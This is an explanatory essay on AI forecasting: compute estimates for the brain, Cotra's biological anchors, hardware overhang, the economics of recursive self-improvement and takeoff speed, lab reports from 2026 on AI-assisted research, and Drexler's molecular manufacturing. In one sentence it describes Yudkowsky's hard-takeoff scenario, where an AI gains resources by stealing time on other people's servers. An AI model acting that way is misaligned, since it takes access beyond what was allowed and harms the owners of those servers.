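The predictions about supercomputers were fairly accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, exceeding Moravec's estimate and falling within Bostrom's window. Japan's Fugaku reached about 4 × 10^17 in 2020, a year before Yudkowsky's trend line reached 10^17. Bostrom noted in 2005 that Blue Gene/L had exceeded Moravec's figure but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI had followed.

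Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked why machine intelligence should follow from growth in computing power. Moravec argued that AI had stalled for thirty years because researchers were stuck with 1-MIPS computers from 1960 to 1990, while general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold. His examples of progress since then were chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power limited progress there. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and faster computers might not help with those. He also pointed out that if computing power set the pace, a government could speed up AI by firing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

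Moravec modeled the suggestion. In his model, a thousand researchers on ordinary workstations achieve full AI in year 20. With ten researchers and a supercomputer each, the hardware is ready in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He concluded that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the circumstances of the time, and that other bottlenecks would appear in more extreme cases.

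Later history has mostly supported Moravec's view. According to Epoch AI, many of the methods that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. Programs acquired their knowledge by learning from huge amounts of data, which also takes a lot of computing power.

Moravec's original method left out the computation needed to create a program. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, still mainly addresses Moravec's question. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do what a brain does, with 10^13 to 10^17 as a plausible range. He gave less weight to estimates based on the retina, partly because it differs from the rest of the brain. But he warned that these figures cover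 only running a program, not creating it. One image-recognition network used about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, while training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much.

Moravec had partly anticipated this. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy the results. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A machine with Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would need about 160,000 years to do that much computation, and his factory computer would need about 160 years.

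Carlsmith's figures also allow a check on Kurzweil's projection. NVIDIA's V100 chip performed about 10^14 FLOP per second and cost roughly $10,000, which is 10^13 per $1,000. Kurzweil's fitted curve gives about 10^15 per $1,000 for 2020, a hundred times more. The comparison is a little unfair because consumer graphics cards were better value than data-centre chips, but the yearly doublings he expected had plainly not continued.

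### Biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When Ajeya Cotra posted the draft in 2020, she said its numbers were "very much in flux". Her "biological anchors" were several guesses, each based on something in biology, at how much computing the training would take with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's summary gives these medians and weights:

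| Basis for the estimate | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
| All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

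The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are too low. "Short" and "long" refer to how much experience a network needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. Cotra thought this could be anything from one second to about thirty years, and it was her largest source of uncertainty.

She then estimated how much computing developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that after 2025 spending would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her median date was about 2050.

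Yudkowsky criticized the whole approach in 2021, including his own teenage forecasts. In his view, the date depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the amount of hardware people have can be read off a graph. The brain shows how much computing evolution's design uses, but that is little evidence of what a different design would need. He pointed out that a brain also runs on 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AI for the year engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected researchers to find methods that needed less computing than the ones Cotra had based her estimates on, which would make her date too late.

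By 2026 Cotra's date looked too late, mostly because she had underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares her assumptions with a review by John Crox that used Epoch's data. She had assumed that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was nearly right about spending and prices, but algorithms became about three times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she had assumed.

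Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She used a longer halving time because she thought progress on a narrow benchmark would overstate progress towards transformative AI. She said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-task anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. At 3.6-fold growth a year, closing that gap takes about 21 years (and longer in Cotra's model, where growth eventually slows). At 10.7-fold, it takes about 11 years, which means 2031. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into a later version of the model, the forecast was 2030. Alexander was impressed that correcting one or two parameters brings the forecast into line with current opinion. But current opinion could also be wrong, and the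 corrected growth rates don't show that any of the anchors is the right target.

The training runs of the mid-2020s are a slightly better test. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than the lifetime anchor but nearly a thousand times less than the next one. AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they haven't yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is some evidence against the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave only 5%, but it doesn't rule out the others.

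Yudkowsky's criticism holds up better as a warning about method than as a prediction. Alexander found that progress had been fairly smooth and that no new paradigm had made Cotra's measurements useless, though Yudkowsky had expected one to. But Cotra's largest error was in estimating the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said was hard to graph.

### Hardware overhang

The same trend line can support an argument for a sudden takeoff. Suppose that computers powerful enough for a human-level mind arrive first, and that the right program comes fifteen years later. With a doubling every 18 months, the money needed to run one such mind at the start would by then run about a thousand. Computing power that is already built and that a new AI method could use at once is called a hardware overhang. An article from the Foresight Institute asks whether AI will come slowly, as Moore's law allows,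 or whether someone will discover its "secret sauce" when the power to run a human mind is already "cheap and plentiful".

Hanson had come close to this idea in his exchange with Moravec. He observed that if adding more workers caused no inefficiency, the best plan would be to stop AI research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

Forecasting the date of AI from a graph of computing power assumes that hardware is the bottleneck, whereas an overhang builds up only if programmers have enough hardware but are missing an idea. Someone who believed Moravec's early dates could therefore take their failure as a sign that AI would come more suddenly when it came. The two arguments can't both be right about the same period, and a person who switches from one to the other as the dates pass will never have to give up the trend line.

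Since about 2010, the record has looked more like the first case, with developers using new hardware almost as fast as they could get it. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Moore's law, at a doubling every 18 months, would give only 1.6-fold, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the supply of computing has also grown, by 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

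A leading AI developer still has some room to expand its computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI had discovered a far better method then, it could have increased its computing seven- to tenfold at most, and only if everyone else had given up their chips. The original argument was based on a much larger increase, from decades of accumulated doublings.

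A better method could also get more out of existing chips. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) was counting the runs one site could do in a month. On 5 December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relayed a statement by Anthropic that most of its leading models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. A commenter thought the company's strongest models might be exceptions. backslashN was worried because many proposals for slowing AI depend on monitoring the largest clusters, and smaller ones may soon be enough.

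The closest thing to a real trial came in 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, a new method that could use chips already installed. Alexander counts it as one of only two kinks in AI progress, the other being the growth of training runs from about 2010. The length of the tasks that models could complete began to rise faster, but over months and years. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, had scored above the earlier trend on Epoch's index of capabilities, which again suggests faster progress rather than a jump.

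One kind of overhang is almost unavoidable, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. A cluster that completes a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days performs about 6 × 10^19 FLOP per second. If a human-level mind needs Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second, the same cluster could run nearly 60,000 of them on the day training ends, or about 600 if it needs Bostrom's 10^17. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts an upper bound of nearly two billion on the number of AI agents that could soon exist worldwide if they all ran on cheap models. But a developer would have to take chips away from paying customers to put that many copies to work on AI research.

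## Does AI that improves AI turn steady growth into a runaway?

A developer that put tens of thousands of copies of an AI to work on AI research would be testing an idea that Extropians argued about in the 1990s. Computing power grew because people worked to increase it. If computers took over that work, each improvement would speed up the next, and steady growth might give way to much faster growth. Good made a similar argument in 1965 without numbers, and Yudkowsky added some in November 1996.

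### Two years, then one, then six months

The exchange began with a disagreement about whether superhuman minds might stop improving at some intermediate level. Hanson thought the answer depended on how quickly getting smarter becomes harder. It might get harder so fast that each smarter generation takes longer than the last to improve on itself, and he said people knew far too little to rule this out.

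On 16 November Yudkowsky replied with a few lines of arithmetic. Computer power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are computers, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. After the first doubling they run twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year, and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to four. Computer power therefore "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". Yudkowsky added that the machines wouldn't have to become smarter, because "recursive Moore's Law" would outpace any rise in a task's difficulty.

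Hanson replied the next day that computer power is not the same thing as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed "a bit more detailed argument" to show that it doubles every two subjective years.

In September 1998, during the discussion of Vinge's ideas, Hanson returned to a longer version of the calculation. He called it the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen, but he still didn't believe it. As far as he knew, doubling times over the previous half century had not shrunk in proportion to the number of people working on computer hardware. He also doubted that hiring twice as many of them next year would halve the doubling time, or that a large group of them could have achieved much in 1700.

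Hanson made a broader objection to Vinge, who expected progress to speed up along with the hardware that did the thinking. Processor speeds had risen enormously in the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of economic growth. Over the hundred thousand years before that, growth had sped up a great deal even though the only processor, the human brain, had not. Finney replied that computers were still a tiny part of the world's thinking power, so their effect might not be visible until they overtook people. Hanson said that even if growth depended on total computing power, and that power kept increasing at its usual rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years. That would be a huge boom, but probably slower than Vinge had in mind.

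Yudkowsky answered Hanson's criticism of his calculation within hours. He conceded that recursive Moore's law "does not describe a plausible situation", since there was no reason to assume that the eighteen-month doubling would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He kept the calculation as an illustration of positive feedback and as a lower bound on the speed of progress, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and minds that were smarter as well as faster. But it is a lower bound only if later doublings are no harder than earlier ones, which Hanson had questioned.

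### How much harder is the next doubling?

A small model shows what the 1996 argument assumes. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the total amount of research that anyone has done on it, and suppose that

S = R^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency (S) doubles when cumulative research (R) doubles. To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.

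Now let AI do the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so research gets done twice as fast. The length of each doubling, compared with the last, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1-r)/r)

When r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, so each doubling takes less time than the last. When r is below 1, the work grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows even though the researchers keep improving.

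The table applies this to Yudkowsky's starting point, a first doubling that takes two years.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 0.50 | 1.4 days | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 32 days | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 8.5 months | 12.6 years | 18 years |
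| 1 | 1.00 | 2 years | 20 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 29 years | 107 years | Never |

The top row represents the 1996 argument. Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling takes two subjective years, however many came before, which holds only in the limit where r is infinitely large. His claim that recursion outruns any task is false in this model, because if each doubling needs more than twice as much research as the last, each one also takes longer.

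Hanson's historical evidence, however, doesn't show that r is below 1. If cumulative research grows at a steady rate, the model gives steady doublings for any value of r, so a growing workforce and a constant doubling time are consistent with an r of 0.7 or 7. Telling these apart requires comparing how fast efficiency grew with how fast research did.

Yudkowsky was writing about computer hardware, where estimates of r fit his argument surprisingly well. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites earlier estimates by Davidson that r was about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for GPUs between 2006 and 2022, with a warning that both may be too high. At r = 7, the series adds up to about four and a half years instead of four.

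The bigger problem is that the calculation speeds up everything a chip company does, but faster researchers would speed up only the thinking. They would still have to wait for factories to install equipment and make the chips. If that wait lasted at least three months per doubling, there would be no runaway at any value of r. The growth rate would level off at no more than four doublings, or sixteenfold, a year, and growth would stay exponential. This is a good reason to look for the feedback loop in software, which a developer can change on chips it already owns.

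### Where the physical limits come in

Nothing can grow to infinity, so the last column of the table only gives a date by which the model must have broken down. The gap between existing computers and the physical limits of computation, which the Extropians found so exciting, determines where growth ends but has very little effect on how long it takes to get there.

Suppose r stays at 2 until software reaches a ceiling. Getting there takes about 20 doublings if the ceiling is a million times higher than the starting point, and about 40 if it is a trillion times higher. If the first doubling takes two years, the first 20 take nearly seven years and the next 20 take less than three days. At r = 0.7, the first thousandfold gain takes a century, so the height of the ceiling hardly matters.

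Headroom matters indirectly, because r must fall to zero at the ceiling, where no amount of research would help, and so must drop below 1 somewhere before it. Forethought argued that the first AI systems able to do all of AI research would probably be well short of the limit, since people are only the first animals clever enough for science and are unlikely to be the cleverest possible. If r started above 1, it would then have more time to stay there. Nobody knows how early it would start to fall.

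### From hardware to returns on thinking

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this at greatest length in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. By then Yudkowsky's case depended on software instead of chips. He thought an AI rewriting itself could improve rapidly inside one small project while the rest of the world carried on as usual.

Hanson argued from economic history that growth had sped up when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. Each time the gains came from many innovations that spread between people, so he expected one project's improvements to be small beside everybody else's. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse in the 1960s as part of a plan to make tools that would help people make better tools. The work influenced nearly every later computer, but the team didn't race ahead of the rest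 of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough, because the mouse made a small part of an engineer's work easier but didn't improve the engineer's brain, which still did the rest.

I think Yudkowsky made the stronger argument about that example, but the example also narrows his claim. A loop has to cover nearly all the work before it can run away, and a program that improves some of its own code or helps with some of its makers' tasks could be in Engelbart's position for a long time.

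He was less convincing when he argued that a truly recursive process should either die out or explode, because anything in between would require an unlikely balance. In the model, exact balance occurs only at r = 1, but a fairly wide range of nearby values produces something like ordinary exponential growth over three orders of magnitude. At r = 0.9, doublings take about twice as long after a thousandfold gain as they did at the start, and at r = 1.1 they take about half as long. Forethought suggested that people might also keep the process near balance by imposing restrictions when progress is frightening and lifting them when it slows, much as governments did with COVID lockdowns.

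Five years after the debate, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky restated the question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to build bigger, faster or better-designed minds, and whether growth runs away depends on how much extra thinking it gains in return.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. In a reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons per old one, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

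It grew that slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when the fragments of split atoms decay. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons that come out at once, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return on each neutron would have been the same, but it would have come much sooner. In Yudkowsky's version of a hard takeoff, the AI gets its early returns promptly, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on other people's servers, whereas the return from building a chip factory is delayed.

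Yudkowsky described two possible outcomes besides an intelligence explosion. In a "fizzle", using intelligence to create more intelligence yields so little that a million copies of John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one would, and it is cheaper to hire people. In the middle case, which he attributed to Hanson, AI gradually takes over more of the economy's thinking, and the economy eventually doubles every one to twelve months.

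His main evidence for an explosion came from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't require exponentially more natural selection. And people made all their later progress, from farming to computers, without being able to use it to get faster neurons or bigger brains.

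The second point explains why an AI's growth might differ from the economy's. The first only weakly supports any particular return, and Yudkowsky himself calls it "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote. It covers only two steps, and it concerns how natural selection searches for better brains, which may have little to do with how an engineer would. Yudkowsky asked people on each side to write down the return curve they believed in, so that others could check it against history. He didn't expect anyone to predict an intelligence explosion as precisely as Fermi predicted his reactor.

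A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argued that self-improvement might fizzle. The Elo ratings of the best chess programs had risen in a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, then intelligence grows only with the logarithm of its inputs, and a self-improving machine would get better at barely more than a constant rate. The post, written by someone who knew computational complexity theory well, called this "very plausible".

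But the choice of Elo points matters a lot. Every 100 points added to the rating gap multiply the stronger player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Neither scale is obviously right for research. To tell whether AI that improves AI leads to a runaway, we need to measure how much sooner each improvement makes the next one arrive, and a chess rating doesn't measure that.

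### Christiano's slow takeoff

In the 2018 blog post *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano focused mostly on what would happen before the loop of AI improving AI was complete. He argued that for almost any task, people can build something that does it badly before they can build something that does it well. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before one that is superb at it. Companies will already be using the mediocre version when the superb one arrives, so progress will have sped up and the world will have changed a lot by then.

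Christiano's "slow" takeoff is quick by most standards. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled over a one-year period. At recent growth rates, a doubling takes more than twenty years.

The best-known counterexample is the human brain. Chimpanzees have almost no technology and people have rockets, yet their brains aren't very different. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, so a small change in what it selected for could produce a large gain in that ability. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should miss fewer gains of this kind.

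Under Amdahl's law, the work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI does half the work instantly and people do the other half at their usual pace, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the speed-up comes from the last few tasks, so it is gradual if AI takes those over gradually. But even if Christiano is right that AI would take over research piece by piece, the final pieces could still bring a very abrupt change.

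### Estimates of the returns

The formula for r lets people estimate it before AI does any research, by comparing how fast efficiency grows in a field with how fast human research in that field grows. Forethought collected the available estimates in 2025. Most came from Epoch AI, which generally measured research by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
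| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimization under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic puzzle) | 3.5 |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant, but its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so r could be above or below 1. Epoch's preliminary internal analysis suggested that r was at least as high for language models. Forethought also made a crude estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer-science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4.

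Forethought then raised its estimate twice, once because better training methods multiply with other improvements, such as tools that let a finished model do more, and once because measurements of efficiency miss the value of new abilities. Each of these might double r, so Forethought's best guess was somewhere between 1 and 4. These adjustments are judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. Without them, the most relevant estimate is 1.4 and might well be 0.8.

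Even with the right r, a second problem remains, because computing power grew along with the number of researchers in all this data. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips. A runaway on fixed hardware would have no extra chips. If doubling the AI workforce without them increased research output by only 41%, r would have to be above 2, not 1, for each doubling to take less time than the last.

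Forethought gave several reasons to think the bottleneck would be less severe than that. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing, which suggests that small experiments can replace large ones. A huge supply of careful AI labour could also catch bugs before experiments start and stop experiments once their results are clear.

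On the other hand, researchers may have kept finding easy improvements because each new generation of hardware let them work at a new scale. With fixed hardware, those improvements would run out faster. Forethought took both considerations into account and lowered its range to between 0.5 and 2. That range includes the balance point, so the estimates allow for either a runaway or a slowdown.

Training adds a delay like the one that slowed Fermi's reactor. If every new generation of AI takes two months to train, ten generations take at least twenty months, whatever r is. A developer could avoid this by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If a new method made training 30 times more efficient, for example, the developer could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Forethought concluded that training time would probably delay a runaway rather than prevent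 it.

### A burst without a runaway

The number r indicates whether progress speeds up after AI takes over the research, but not how fast it is at the start. Forethought expected the pace to jump at the start, because a developer could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of the AI or more on its training cluster. It estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency every six months or so, and guessed that a workforce of this size might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

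If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the entire infinite series would fit into less than three months unless something stopped it.

A large, one-off increase in the research workforce could therefore produce a takeoff within a year or so without a runaway, even with the usual diminishing returns. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation had no such increase. It started at the ordinary human pace of two years per doubling, and all the acceleration came from recursion. For the first year, Forethought's guess about the starting pace matters as much as its estimate of r, but there is less evidence for it. Forethought acknowledged that the first AI systems able to do research might need thousands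 of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

Experts still disagreed when Forethought was writing. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes some observers who expected full automation of AI research and a rapid acceleration, and others who saw AI tools as a "mundane extension" of earlier software.

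### What the laboratories reported in 2026

By autumn 2026 AI was writing most of the code at leading laboratories, and several of them published figures on how this had affected their research. Google DeepMind's were the most sobering. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

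Other figures from the report show how both can be true. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. Under Amdahl's law, a laboratory in that position could repeatedly double the amount of code its AI writes without getting new models much sooner.

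On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. He did not claim that the process runs without people (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

The two accounts could both be true. AI can contribute a lot to a new model without speeding up progress, especially if the older sources of progress are getting harder to exploit. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, after most of the work behind the October report, and the pace of research may have changed since that work. But a company can also release models more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. The October finding came from an assessment of whether research had sped up, and the November remark came from an interview about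 a successful product, so I'd give the October finding more weight until Google publishes new measurements.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI progress had become noticeably faster since the summer and that AI's growing role in building its successors was an important reason, according to the Chinese-language article *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (凤凰网, 2026). The article gives no figures for this, and Amodei was arguing for slowing development.

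Outsiders can check some of this against public records. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that about 500 contributors made to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, between April 2025 and June 2026. It used three AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. If the estimates are roughly right, this is good evidence that some programmers have become much more productive. But research also involves deciding what to build and finding out whether it works.

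In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, looked for a change of pace around January 2026 in several kinds of published discovery (METR 2026, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*). The discovery of software security flaws had sped up sharply, and the discovery of mathematical results had sped up somewhat. Optimizations, which most resemble the improvements that would drive a software runaway, showed no dramatic change. METR pointed out that laboratories may be keeping discoveries to themselves. They have an obvious reason to do so with methods that make AI cheaper to train.

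The most detailed account from inside a laboratory is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). Until June, OpenAI's coding agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing per day on them. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

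If an agent's day were as productive as a person's, OpenAI's research workforce would have quadrupled. The company didn't claim anything like a fourfold speed-up, writing instead that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but that overall progress would probably lag behind its measurements. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results.

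OpenAI also said that computing power could become a more important limit as others disappear, and that its own supply had grown a lot while the number of experiments was rising. In August the company restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, for security reasons. The following week, one group of training experiments used 59% less computing power on Astra-class models. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models that same week, so they evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on.

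## What did Drexler propose, and how far has molecular manufacturing got?

Researchers have to wait for factories to make their chips, however fast they think. Drexler's work gave the Extropians a reason to expect this wait to disappear. He proposed molecular factories that would copy themselves within hours and make computers far better than any chip. He first called the idea nanotechnology, but renamed it molecular manufacturing because other scientists had begun to use "nanotechnology" for almost any work on very small things.

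### From Feynman's lecture to *Nanosystems*

In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a lecture called "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He said he would discuss "only what is possible in principle" and leave out how to do it, as Scientific American's *Plenty of Room Indeed* recounts. He imagined a series of machines that each build a smaller one, and saw nothing in physics to stop people from eventually placing atoms one at a time. He also wanted computers with wires only 10 to 100 atoms thick.

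Drexler based his proposal on living cells. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order they specify, so it is a programmable machine that builds things out of molecules. In a 1981 paper, Drexler suggested that engineers could design new proteins as parts for other machines of this kind. In *Engines of Creation*, he described "assemblers", which would hold reactive molecules in position until they bonded, and could build more assemblers.

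*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, describes a desktop factory that uses the same chemistry. Conveyors carry small molecules to rows of tools, each tool presses its molecule against a workpiece until a bond forms, and larger arms join the finished pieces into bigger ones. Drexler called the bonding step mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random under conditions chosen to favour the right reaction, whereas in mechanosynthesis they meet only when the machine brings them together.

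Heat makes this difficult, because it shakes small objects. At absolute temperature T, an arm of stiffness s typically strays from its intended position by

√(kT/s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. If the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre, this comes to 0.02 nanometres at room temperature. An arm a hundred times softer strays by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Drexler wanted to place molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, so he designed his machines out of stiff, diamond-like materials.

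### A factory that doubles

Small machines can work very fast. If the tips of two arms move at the same speed, an arm a million times shorter completes each stroke in a millionth of the time. A one-metre robot arm might make one movement per second, so a one-micrometre arm could make a million. Drexler expected about that rate, according to a 2015 Open Philanthropy review that lists claims from *Nanosystems*. If each movement adds one atom, a factory with one arm for every ten billion of its atoms can assemble its own weight in 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. Drexler gave the same figure as the upper limit for a factory's doubling time.

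If a one-kilogram factory of this kind were used only to make more factories, 30 doublings would produce about a billion kilograms of them, or a million tonnes. This would take 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days.

The last doubling would add half a million tonnes in under three hours. Most of this would be carbon, and supplying it would take most of the natural gas the world extracts in that time. If a kilogram of factory took as much energy to make as a kilogram of aluminium, the factories would also need more than a tenth of the power the world uses. Drexler's doubling time therefore applies only while raw materials, electricity and cooling are plentiful. After a few days, growth would depend on how fast people or machines could build pipelines and power stations.

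Fast self-replication is possible, because the bacterium *E. coli* can double in about 20 minutes when it has enough food. But nobody knew whether a machine made of diamond could do anything similar.

### Computers made of rods

*Nanosystems* also describes a mechanical computer, probably the one behind Yudkowsky's "fast infrastructures". It represents bits by the positions of rods a few atoms thick. A rod can slide only if no knob on a crossing rod blocks its path. Combinations of these rods can carry out any logical operation.

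Each gate would fill about ten cubic nanometres, switch in 0.1 nanoseconds and give off less than 10^-21 joules of heat. That much heat is below the Landauer limit at room temperature, so the gate can't be erasing a bit each time it switches. Drexler's figures therefore depend on reversible computing. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who became one of the main advocates of molecular manufacturing, published his own designs for reversible mechanical logic in 1993.

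A complete computer would use more energy than its gates alone and carry out about 10^16 instructions per joule. If an instruction is worth roughly one FLOP, that is a thousand times more efficient than the AI chips of 2025, but still about three and a half orders of magnitude below Forethought's ceiling for ordinary computers. Drexler also described compact machines that perform 10^21 instructions per second. At his efficiency they would give off 100,000 watts, the amount of heat he thought a coolant could remove from a cubic centimetre. A computer the size of a sugar cube would match ten million human brains by Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, or ten thousand by Bostrom's higher estimate.

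### What a design on paper can show

Drexler used a method he called exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what a technology could do before anyone can build it. An exploratory engineer prefers designs that are easy to analyse and leaves generous margins for error, even if better designs probably exist. For example, Drexler expected electronic computers to be faster, but he designed mechanical ones because he could calculate the behaviour of rods and knobs with more confidence.

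Similar theoretical work preceded spaceflight. In 1903, 54 years before Sputnik, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could leave the Earth. Drexler later compared his own work to the studies of spaceflight done before Sputnik. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* uses the history of computing to make a similar case for theory. Engineers knew about electrical relays in the 1820s, but built relay computers only much later, because nobody had a good theory of computation.

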